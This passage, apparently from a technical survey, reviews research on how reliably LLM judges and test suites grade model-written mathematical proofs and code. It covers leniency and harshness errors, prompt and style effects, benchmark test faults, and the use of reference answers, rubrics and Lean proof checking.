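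### Passing flawed proofs and failing valid ones

When a model is very good, judges' failing of valid proofs can matter more than their passing of flawed ones, which is the error the studies focus on. Suppose 95% of a new model's proofs are valid and the judges keep the error rates they had under QEDBench's expert rubric. DeepSeek-V3 would then pass only 85% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro 89%, so both would underrate the model. Llama 4 Maverick, by far the worst judge, would pass 96%, close to the true rate, but only because it passes nearly everything.

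Automated judges may reject valid proofs that take an unusual route, but there is little evidence on this. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's harshness to a reliance on standard proof templates, but they do not report how often judges rejected unusual proofs compared with conventional ones. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask the experts to mark which valid proofs depart from the expected method, then compare the judge's sensitivity on those with its sensitivity on the rest.

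### Writing style

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two worked answers to a mathematics problem and asked which were correct. When exactly one was correct, the judges did well if it came from the better model, but often got fewer than 20% of cases right if it came from the weaker one. They seem to have preferred the better model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because better models write more convincingly.

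Stephan and colleagues could also predict 70–75% of the verdicts from surface features such as the sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. This is limited evidence that the judges relied on style, because better models have a recognisable style and are also right more often, so style would partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. The judges were open models from 2024, now long outdated, and the problems had short final answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about proofs.

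In *QEDBench*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and some of that may be because denser proofs really were better. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores showed no such pattern. Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) found in *GTBench* that human graders and an automated judge disagreed most about graduate-level proofs that were long-winded or nearly complete. The study used only 11 proof problems, and some pairs of human graders agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.48).

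Style effects of this size would not change many scores on their own. They matter more when an evaluator compares a new model with an older one that writes less well, because the judge may give the new model's wrong proofs credit that it would not give the older model's.

### Grading with only the problem and the proof

The QEDBench judges had a detailed rubric for each problem, but evaluators often don't have one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without one. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models graded model-written proofs from three collections of olympiad problems as correct or incorrect. Where human experts had marked the proofs out of 7, only those with full marks counted as correct.

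Averaged over collections and prompts, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% (J = 0.53) for Qwen3.5-35B, a small model, to 87.7% (J = 0.75) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent, measured by how often a judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on a proof. They rejected valid proofs about as often as the large models did, but accepted flawed ones 13 percentage points more often on average.

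Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in how the judges came to pass flawed proofs. In one, the judge repeated the proof's invalid step and endorsed it. In the other, it identified a missing argument, supplied one, and passed the proof as if the author had included that argument. A judge that is good at mathematics may be especially prone to the second mistake because it is better at filling gaps.

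A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mostly because the model began to reject valid proofs. It may have treated steps as unjustified when their justification appeared elsewhere in the proof. Evaluators who make a judge stricter so that it passes fewer bad proofs should therefore remeasure how many valid proofs it rejects.

The researchers then had an AI coding agent search for better prompts. It produced 12, each telling the judge to look for a different weakness, such as false lemmas or conclusions that do not follow. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, found the real error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of these prompts, compared with 108 with the strictest single prompt. The reference list of errors came from another model, GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers checked only 15 of its entries by hand.

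With some of the 12 prompts, the judge often rejected valid proofs, in the worst case 37.3% of the time, so failing a proof after any single rejection would exclude far too many valid ones. The final version uses eight prompts, one of them five times, and passes a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the large models. Running the best single prompt 12 times helped less, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

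Naik and colleagues conclude that checking proofs does not require a frontier model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about pass/fail grading when the judge has a reference solution. But the proofs came from collections published in 2025, and the models that wrote them are older than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A small judge that matches those two at grading older models' proofs may still fail on proofs from a model better than all of them.

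### Why the studies disagree

Dekoninck and colleagues describe language models as human-level judges. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between two humans. It was the best of the 13 models tested (GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, less than the 64% it would have scored by rejecting every proof). GPT-5 passed at most 17% of the flawed proofs, even assuming that every disagreement was a flawed proof it had passed. GPT-5.2 Pro, a later model, passed 38% of the flawed proofs on QEDBench.

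Part of the gap probably comes from how the studies define a flawed proof. QEDBench counts a judge as having passed a flawed proof if it gives 0.9 to a proof the experts scored at 0.75, even though those scores differ only over whether a small slip is an oversight or an error. QEDBench's judges also had to give a score before writing any explanation, and its problems were more advanced.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the proof. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 judged its own proofs with 76.9% accuracy and other models' proofs with 85–88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs.

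Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) got much worse results in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by planting the errors themselves. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added errors that should lower the mark by a set amount. This gave 48 solutions to grade from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. The best judge reached 0.53 when given only the problem and the solution being graded, and every judge stayed below 0.70 even when also given a correct solution and a marking scheme. With that help, Gemini 3 Pro still gave about 1.4 marks too many on average.

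A planted error is hard to spot because everything around it comes from an official solution. A very capable model's mistakes may look similar, with one bad step in an otherwise excellent proof, so planted errors could show how well a judge would grade a strong model better than proofs full of obvious errors do. However, models may make different mistakes from the ones people think to plant, and 48 solutions to six problems give only a rough estimate.

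### Research-level proofs

Almost all of this evidence comes from competitions and university courses. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) lists the agreement between judges and experts on research-level proofs as a question for future work.

One QEDBench problem required a rotationally symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which a known theorem rules out for six or more sets. Llama 4 Maverick gave 0.9 to a solution that claimed to construct one. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 0.5 to the same kind of claim, even though it identified the diagram as impossible.

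The human grades were not much more reliable. The expert comments describe the problem as research-level and Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution as wrong, yet that solution received 0.75. Gemini's solution received 0.5 for finding the right paper and summarising it plausibly, although the expert did not consider the summary a proof. Another grade came from an expert who had not fully read the paper that the solution relied on. If experts grade this way, a judge's disagreement with them is weak evidence that the judge was wrong.

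## Where automated judges fail on code

A judge can read a program, as it would a proof, and decide whether it does what the task asked. The evaluator can also run the program on a *test suite*, a set of inputs with checks on the results. This shows only what the program does on those inputs. A test suite can fail correct programs and pass wrong ones, so it has a sensitivity and a specificity, just as a judge does.

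### A worked example

Suppose the task is to take a list of meetings in one room, each with a start and end hour, and return the periods when the room is occupied. A model writes this Python function:

```python
def occupied(meetings):
    periods = []
    for start, end in sorted(meetings):
        if periods and start <= periods[-1][1]:
            periods[-1][1] = end
        else:
            periods.append([start, end])
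    return periods
```

The function takes the meetings in order of start time. If a meeting starts before the current period ends, the function moves the end of that period to the end of the meeting. Otherwise it starts a new period. It correctly merges meetings at 9–11, 10–12 and 14–15 into 9–12 and 14–15, and it also handles an empty list and meetings listed out of order. Together, these three tests run every line of the code, and the function passes them all.

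If the room is booked from 9 to 17, with a second meeting from 10 to 11, the function opens a period from 9 to 17 and then moves its end to 11, so the room appears to be free from 11 onward. The faulty line should keep the later of the two end times.

A judge could easily miss this, because the code matches the standard solution except for a missing call to `max`. If the judge traces an example, it will probably pick meetings that only partly overlap, as the tests did. To catch the bug this way, it has to pick an example where one meeting lies inside another.

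Both methods can also reject a correct program. Once someone has fixed the line, a judge might object that meetings at 9–10 and 10–11 should count as separate periods, a requirement the task doesn't include. A test might compare the result with `[[9, 12], [14, 15]]` and reject a correct function that returns tuples such as `(9, 12)`, because Python doesn't treat a list and a tuple as equal.

### Judges that pass too much

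In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore had 14 models write feedback on 366 buggy Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models, about 6,000 in all. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones, which gave wrong advice or referred to code that the student had not written.

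A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 has a J of only 0.21. It would still agree with the experts on 91% of the comments, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments and passed 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. It would agree with the experts on only about 82% of comments, but its J of 0.37 is well above that of a typical judge in the study. Jain and colleagues nonetheless present its results as a sign that a strong model can be a poor judge.

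Judges can be just as lenient with programs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges, all now long outdated. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, passed half of the wrong functions it read. A newer model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did better in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), where it judged formal specifications (statements in logic of what a program must do) that it had written itself. It passed 310 of the 336 specifications that agreed with the test cases and 49 of the 191 that did not, for a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.74.

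### Judges that reject correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite error. They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models whether each solution met the task's requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows results for two of the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

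| Judge | Prompt | Correct programs passed | Buggy programs failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 73.8% | 97.6% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | Explain | 41.5% | 100% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | Explain and fix | 26.8% | 100% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 73.8% | 97.6% | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain | 65.9% | 98.8% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Explain and fix | 64.0% | 99.4% | 0.63 |

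The effect varies between models. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its verdict, and more when it also had to offer a fix. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse. A judge that works through the code before deciding might behave differently.

Jin and Chen categorized 4,190 of the explanations that judges gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half (48.2%), the judge alleged a logic error, often without giving an input that would demonstrate it. In another 14.1%, the judge added a requirement that the task did not contain. In 13.2%, it alleged a boundary error, such as counting one item too many, and in 11.7% it misread the task.

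Even when the judges were right to reject a program, they often gave the wrong reason. Their explanations named the right kind of bug in only 38% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. A judge that reports a nonexistent bug is still scored as correct if the program happens to contain a real one, so its measured specificity can overstate its ability to detect bugs.

A different prompt may help. In an earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) had judges describe what the program should do, then what the code actually does, and then compare the two. GPT-4o passed 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs this way, compared with 52.4% when asked only for a verdict. But every program in the study was correct, so the results don't show whether the new prompt also makes judges pass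 more buggy programs. The same model scored 73.8% a year later with a prompt similar to the verdict-only one, so none of these figures is very stable.

### How both findings can be true

The difference in results is probably due partly to the tasks. All the students' programs had bugs, and a judge that passed a comment was usually agreeing that the program had a particular fault. In the Jin and Chen studies, a judge that claimed to find a fault was failing the program. A model that too readily judges code faulty would therefore look lenient in the first setting and harsh in the second. Neither group tested this explanation, and it can't account for GPT-4 Turbo's leniency towards wrong functions.

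The studies also had different kinds of errors. Many of Jin and Chen's bugs were small faults planted in short functions, and the stronger judges caught nearly all of them on HumanEval. The wrong functions and invalid comments in the other two studies came from models' real attempts at the tasks, so they were probably more plausible. A model that is better than its judge will make errors of this second kind.

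Prompt changes other than requests for explanations also affect judges. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) added irrelevant cues to prompts while leaving the code unchanged. Many cues pushed the judge towards one of the two options, which raised its accuracy when that option was correct and lowered it when it was not. A distracting remark cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

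As with proofs, the share of wrong answers determines which type of judging error affects the score more. The table applies the error rates above to two hypothetical models, one that answers correctly 50% of the time and one that does so 95% of the time.

| Judge | J | Score for the 50% model | Score for the 95% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable judge (sensitivity 0.96, specificity 0.25) | 0.21 | 86% | 95% |
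| GPT-4o, verdict only | 0.71 | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, explain and fix | 0.27 | 13% | 25% |

The agreeable judge gives the strong model the right score, but it would give nearly the same score to a much weaker model. GPT-4o with the short prompt is far better at telling correct code from incorrect code, but it scores the strong model 25 points too low.

### Choosing between a right and a wrong program

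*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The answers were programs, repairs to faulty programs, or unit tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 82.1%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 79.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 59.1%. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

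On the hard programming pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 62.2%, and most of the other judges did worse than guessing. But Jiang and colleagues called a pair hard if few of the leading judges got it right, so the low scores partly result from how the pairs were chosen. Their breakdown by which model wrote the programs is more informative.

| Judge | Programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
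|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5% | 82.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.4% | 77.6% | 69.0% |
| Average of 12 judges | 79.5% | 69.3% | 62.1% |

Judges did worst on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally the strongest coder of the three models. This could be because its mistakes are subtler or because they occur on harder problems, since each pair comes from a problem the model solved on one attempt and failed on another. Evaluators face the same difficulty either way, because a strong model's mistakes will mostly be on hard problems.

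These scores overstate how well the judges would grade one program at a time. When Jiang and colleagues had ten judges rate each program separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie. Even when the judges saw both programs together, swapping the programs' order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

A program counted as right in CodeJudgeBench if it passed the tests of an existing benchmark, so any fault in those tests would count as a fault in the judges. Crupi and colleagues found such faults in a benchmark called CoderEval when they checked it before use. An empty function passed the tests for nine of its 230 Java problems, and a function that only returned a fixed value passed for another 17. The benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests for 59 of its 460 Java and Python problems.

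Most recent audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of an issue and has to write a *patch*, a change that resolves it. The developers who originally fixed the issue wrote most of the tests used to judge the patch, and they designed them to check their own fix, not every possible fix.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write extra tests for code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and further tests to catch them. The expanded tests rejected 2,184, or about one in five, of the 11,041 patches by 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. An earlier study, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), had found only 7.8% of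 passing patches to be wrong.

One of the issues asked developers to pass a database password through an environment variable, whose value must be a string. The original test used only a string password, so 25 patches passed without converting other types. They fail the new test, which uses a password that isn't a string. The human developer's patch did include the conversion, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. It is debatable whether the new test closes a gap or adds a requirement, and some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be acceptable.

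Even a correct patch may not be good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote them. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had actually adopted.

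Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were just badly written, so the result does not mean that half were wrong. Unlike human developers, the models could not revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Tests that fail correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly of two kinds. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used a different name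 failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a patch that fixed three.

METR found far less of this. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. Both results can be true, because a test that would reject some correct solutions may have rejected only incorrect patches so far. The engineers also looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely.

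A few requirements missing from the prompts can reduce a model's score to almost zero. For *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap*, Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) wrote 96 new quantum programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra at first scored 0% on one topic and 1.2% on another because the tests checked quantities that the prompts never specified. Without those checks, the same programs scored 94.1% and 92.9%. In an older benchmark, the team found unit tests that never ran.

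Language models tend to write tests that are too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that were fairly good at judging programs wrote test suites that caught 94% to 99.8% of wrong solutions but passed only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Keeping only the suites that passed a known correct solution reduced the share of correct programs rejected to below 5%.

### Why test suites need rechecking

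Faulty tests matter more as models improve, because they can account for a larger share of the remaining failures. The 82 faulty problems that OpenAI found make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, whereas Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. The best model at the time of the audit scored 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved. The 82 faulty problems could explain most of those failures, but only a minority of the failures when the leading model scored 40%.

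Over-specific tests can reward a strong model for having seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, but they reviewed only the 286 that an automated filter had flagged, so their count excludes any broken tasks that the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, a narrower category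 that leaves out tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the top score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. But better models also make checking cheaper. OpenAI used coding agents to run the tests and inspect failed attempts, which would have cost far too much to do by hand.

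### When to read, when to run and when to do both

Running the code is better than reading it when the task specifies what the program should do and someone can write tests for it. The evaluator should first try the tests on a known correct solution, another correct one that works differently, and a few bad programs, including one that does nothing. Reading is necessary to judge qualities that tests don't capture, such as whether a patch is clear enough to maintain or whether a comment would help a student.

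If the model is strong, it is worth using both tests and a judge. The judge can read the programs that passed the tests and, for each fault it alleges, supply an input that should expose the fault, along with the correct result. The evaluator then runs the program on that input. In the meeting-room example, a judge that suggested 9–17 and 10–11 would expose the fault in one run, while a vague complaint about the logic would give the evaluator nothing to run. A person or a trusted solution still has to confirm the expected result, because judges sometimes get it wrong. Even the best judge in CodeJudgeBench picked the correct unit test out of two only 79.5% of the time.

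Jin and Chen automated a check on judges' rejections of code. When a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions. They overruled the judge if only the original passed the tests, or if both versions passed and behaved identically. On HumanEval, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though slightly more bugs got through with most of the judges. But the procedure relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and an evaluator who already has good tests could use them without a judge.

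Programs that fail the tests are also worth reading, especially when several strong models fail the same test. Seefried and colleagues looked for failures that models shared, and on 17 tasks they traced these failures to code that the benchmark itself imported.

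## Giving the judge reference answers, rubrics and formal checks

A judge that has to solve a problem before it can grade an answer is limited by its own ability. Evaluators can remove much of this limit by giving the judge information that the model under test lacks. The most common kind is a *reference answer*, a correct solution to the problem. In the earlier example, a judge that got 80 of 100 yes/no questions right scored a perfect model at 80%. With the correct answers in its prompt, the same judge would only have to compare the model's answers to them, and the model would score 100%.

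*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) calls such help *privileged information*. The term comes from Vladimir Vapnik, who used it for extra material that helps a learner, such as explanations of solutions. For a judge, it can include reference answers, grading guidelines for a particular question, people's ratings of other models' answers to that question, search results, or a written description of an image.

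### Experiments with privileged information

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues first used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with two responses and a label for the better one. With added guidelines, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy at picking the better response rose from 88.1% to 94.4%. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 82.1% to 88.0%, about the same as Pro without guidelines. Flash gained most on deliberately tricky chat prompts, from 63.5% to 77.2%. The guidelines were general, and none contained the solution to a particular question. A model had distilled most of them from 20 rated responses per category. Part of the gain may come from the judge learning which kinds of response this benchmark labels as better.

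Their other two tests did use reference answers. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, the judges also received guidelines and image descriptions. The judges' correlation with the average of five human raters more than doubled, and they were closer to that average than individual raters were. The reference answer contributed the most to the improvement.

The hardest test used 148 olympiad-level mathematics problems, of which GPT-4 Turbo had solved only 10%. Experts compared 136 pairs of solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge when given the reference solution, reaching a correlation of 0.71 with the experts, a gain of 0.37. However, a simple program that only compared final answers with the answer key reached 0.60 and beat all but three of the judges given the reference solution. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from knowing the final answer.

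All of those pairs included a solution by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matters because privileged information did not remove judges' preference for their own responses. On Vibe-Eval, 43.3% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors favoured its own response when it had no privileged information, and 45.5% did when it had some. These percentages are consistent with as few as 30 errors without the information and 11 with it. If those are the real counts, self-favouring errors fell from 13 to 5 because the judge made fewer errors of every kind.

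All of these models are long outdated. The experiments establish that a reference helps, but they provide little evidence about how much more capable a model can be than a current judge and still be graded reliably.

### Cheap judges with a reference solution

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Benjamin Grayzel asked whether a judge with a reference solution still needs to be a leading model. He used IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, and a mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass. Each judge saw the problem, a correct solution, the attempted proof and a general grading guide.

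On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the experts' pass/fail decisions 87.5% and 86.0% of the time. A majority vote of those two and a third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 85.5%, the same as Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.0%. The cheap options cost 4 to 100 times less. A judge that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%, so the useful range of scores is narrow, and 200 proofs are too few to rank the leading judges. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% came from the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%.

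Only the cheap judges graded all 1,000 proofs, of which the experts had passed 341.

| Judge or rule | Agreement with experts | Valid proofs passed | Flawed proofs failed | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.2% | 90.4% | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 95.3% | 72.2% | 0.68 |
| Pass if at least two judges pass | 86.3% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 0.75 |
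| Pass only if all three pass | 87.9% | 77.7% | 93.2% | 0.71 |

The experts had failed 45 of the 310 proofs that all three judges passed, or about one in seven. This figure overstates the judges' errors, because they could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 and had to round a mostly sound proof with a gap down to 1 or up to 6. The experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5. In a blind regrading of 25 of the 45, GPT-5.5 agreed with the judges on 10.

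The one-in-seven figure also depends on the low share of valid proofs in this benchmark. If 95% of a model's proofs were valid and the error rates stayed the same, only about one unanimous pass in 200 would be wrong. The larger problem would be rejected valid proofs, which would lower the model's score to 74% under the unanimous rule and 87% under the majority rule. The unanimous rule is useful for collecting proofs that are probably right, but it is a poor way to estimate a strong model's accuracy unless the evaluator corrects the score afterwards.

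Grayzel credits the reference solution with closing the gap between cheap and leading judges, but he did not run the judges without it. He relies instead on Naik and colleagues, who graded proofs without references and found that small models trailed. The two studies used different judges and partly different proofs, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The ranking of Grayzel's three cheap judges also changed on a second set of 435 proofs, where Gemma went from worst to best and DeepSeek from best to worst.

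### Rubrics

A rubric tells the judge what earns credit and may also include a correct answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tried to separate the two. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times against rubrics that a stronger model had extracted from the official documents.

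The choice of judge made little difference to the scores, accounting for 0.2% of their variation, while the answer being graded accounted for 95.6%. Luna's own answers earned 79% of full marks at low effort and 93% at high effort, but as a judge it gave almost the same scores at both settings. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also gave much the same scores.

Lin also had the judges grade two dummy answer sheets, one blank and one containing the official answers. The blank sheet got zero every time and the official answers averaged 99%. Any evaluator can easily run this check, and it would have exposed the judge in QEDBench that gave partial credit to error messages.

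Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured how well the judges still agreed, using the intraclass correlation. This is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

- With the full rubric, the correlation was 0.880.
- Without the criteria and mark levels, but with the official answer, it was 0.888.
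- Without the official answer as well, it fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and judges that reasoned for longer stayed closer to the original scores.

On a mathematics question and a civics question, the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones without the key, presumably because they could work out the answer themselves. On questions where they needed the key, most of the difference they saw between good and bad answers disappeared without it.

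The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. No person graded the answers, so the study shows that the judges agree with one another, but they could all be wrong. Only five of the 12 questions separated the answers much to begin with. Three had no official answer, so the second and third conditions were the same for those questions. The judges also gave every model's essays nearly the same mark whatever guidance they had, which could mean that the essays were equally good or that the judges could not tell them apart.

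*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found a different result for proofs. Five experts marked 435 model-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7, and six judges graded a set of them with different kinds of help. Each problem's marking scheme listed the marks for each step. The table gives the judges' average distance from the experts' marks, so lower is better.

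| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. DeepSeek-R1 was far worse than GPT-5 when both judged without help, but with the marking scheme it came closer to the experts than GPT-5 did without help.

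This result may conflict with Lin's partly because the studies used different kinds of questions. An official answer to a short exam question contains nearly everything a grader needs, but a reference proof doesn't show how many marks a half-finished argument deserves. The two studies also measured different things. Ma and colleagues compared judges with experts who had used the same marking schemes, so some of the improvement may come from sharing the experts' conventions rather than from finding more errors. That part of the improvement would matter less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a proof is valid.

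The schemes also need checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them good.

### What references cannot do

Of the 40 reference answers that Krumdick and colleagues took from MT-Bench, 15 were wrong. A judge that follows a wrong reference marks correct answers wrong and accepts answers that repeat the mistake. This is a greater danger when evaluating a strong model, which is more likely to be right where the reference is wrong. When the model and the reference disagree, it is worth having an expert check both.

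A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by those references. On a set of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. A reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

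The result is less worrying for an evaluator with good references, because many of the replacements were absurd and judges resisted them most where they had strong beliefs. Lee and colleagues also looked at questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly, which is the case that matters when the model is better than its judge. On these questions, judges followed the true reference about as well as they followed their own wrong answer when that was given as the reference. The remaining risk is with answers that overturn something well known, such as the Jacobian counterexample.

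Even when the reference is correct, a judge that scores an explanation by how closely it matches the reference will mark down a clearer or more complete one. In mathematics, such a judge can also mark down valid but unfamiliar methods. *RefGrader* (2025) uses a grading prompt that accepts alternative steps if they are logically valid and do not contradict key facts in the reference solution. The second condition is sensible when the reference is right. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the marking scheme as a guide to the expected route and to credit valid alternatives.

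A model's training data may include the published solutions to competition problems that a judge uses as references. The judge then has no information that the model lacks, and the model's score reflects memory. The three models that wrote proofs for Ma and colleagues scored lower on problems released after their training data ended, although the newer problems may also have been harder.

An open problem has no reference answer to give the judge. Sometimes the answer is still easy to check, as the Jacobian counterexample was. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a way to check that a long argument is valid without knowing in advance how it should go.

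### Formal proof checking

*Lean* is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Checking the steps requires no insight into why the proof works, so the kernel can check a proof that no person or model could assess by reading. Unlike a test suite, a formal proof covers every case in its statement.

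On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

Lean's users certified it as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks behind that verdict:

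1. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

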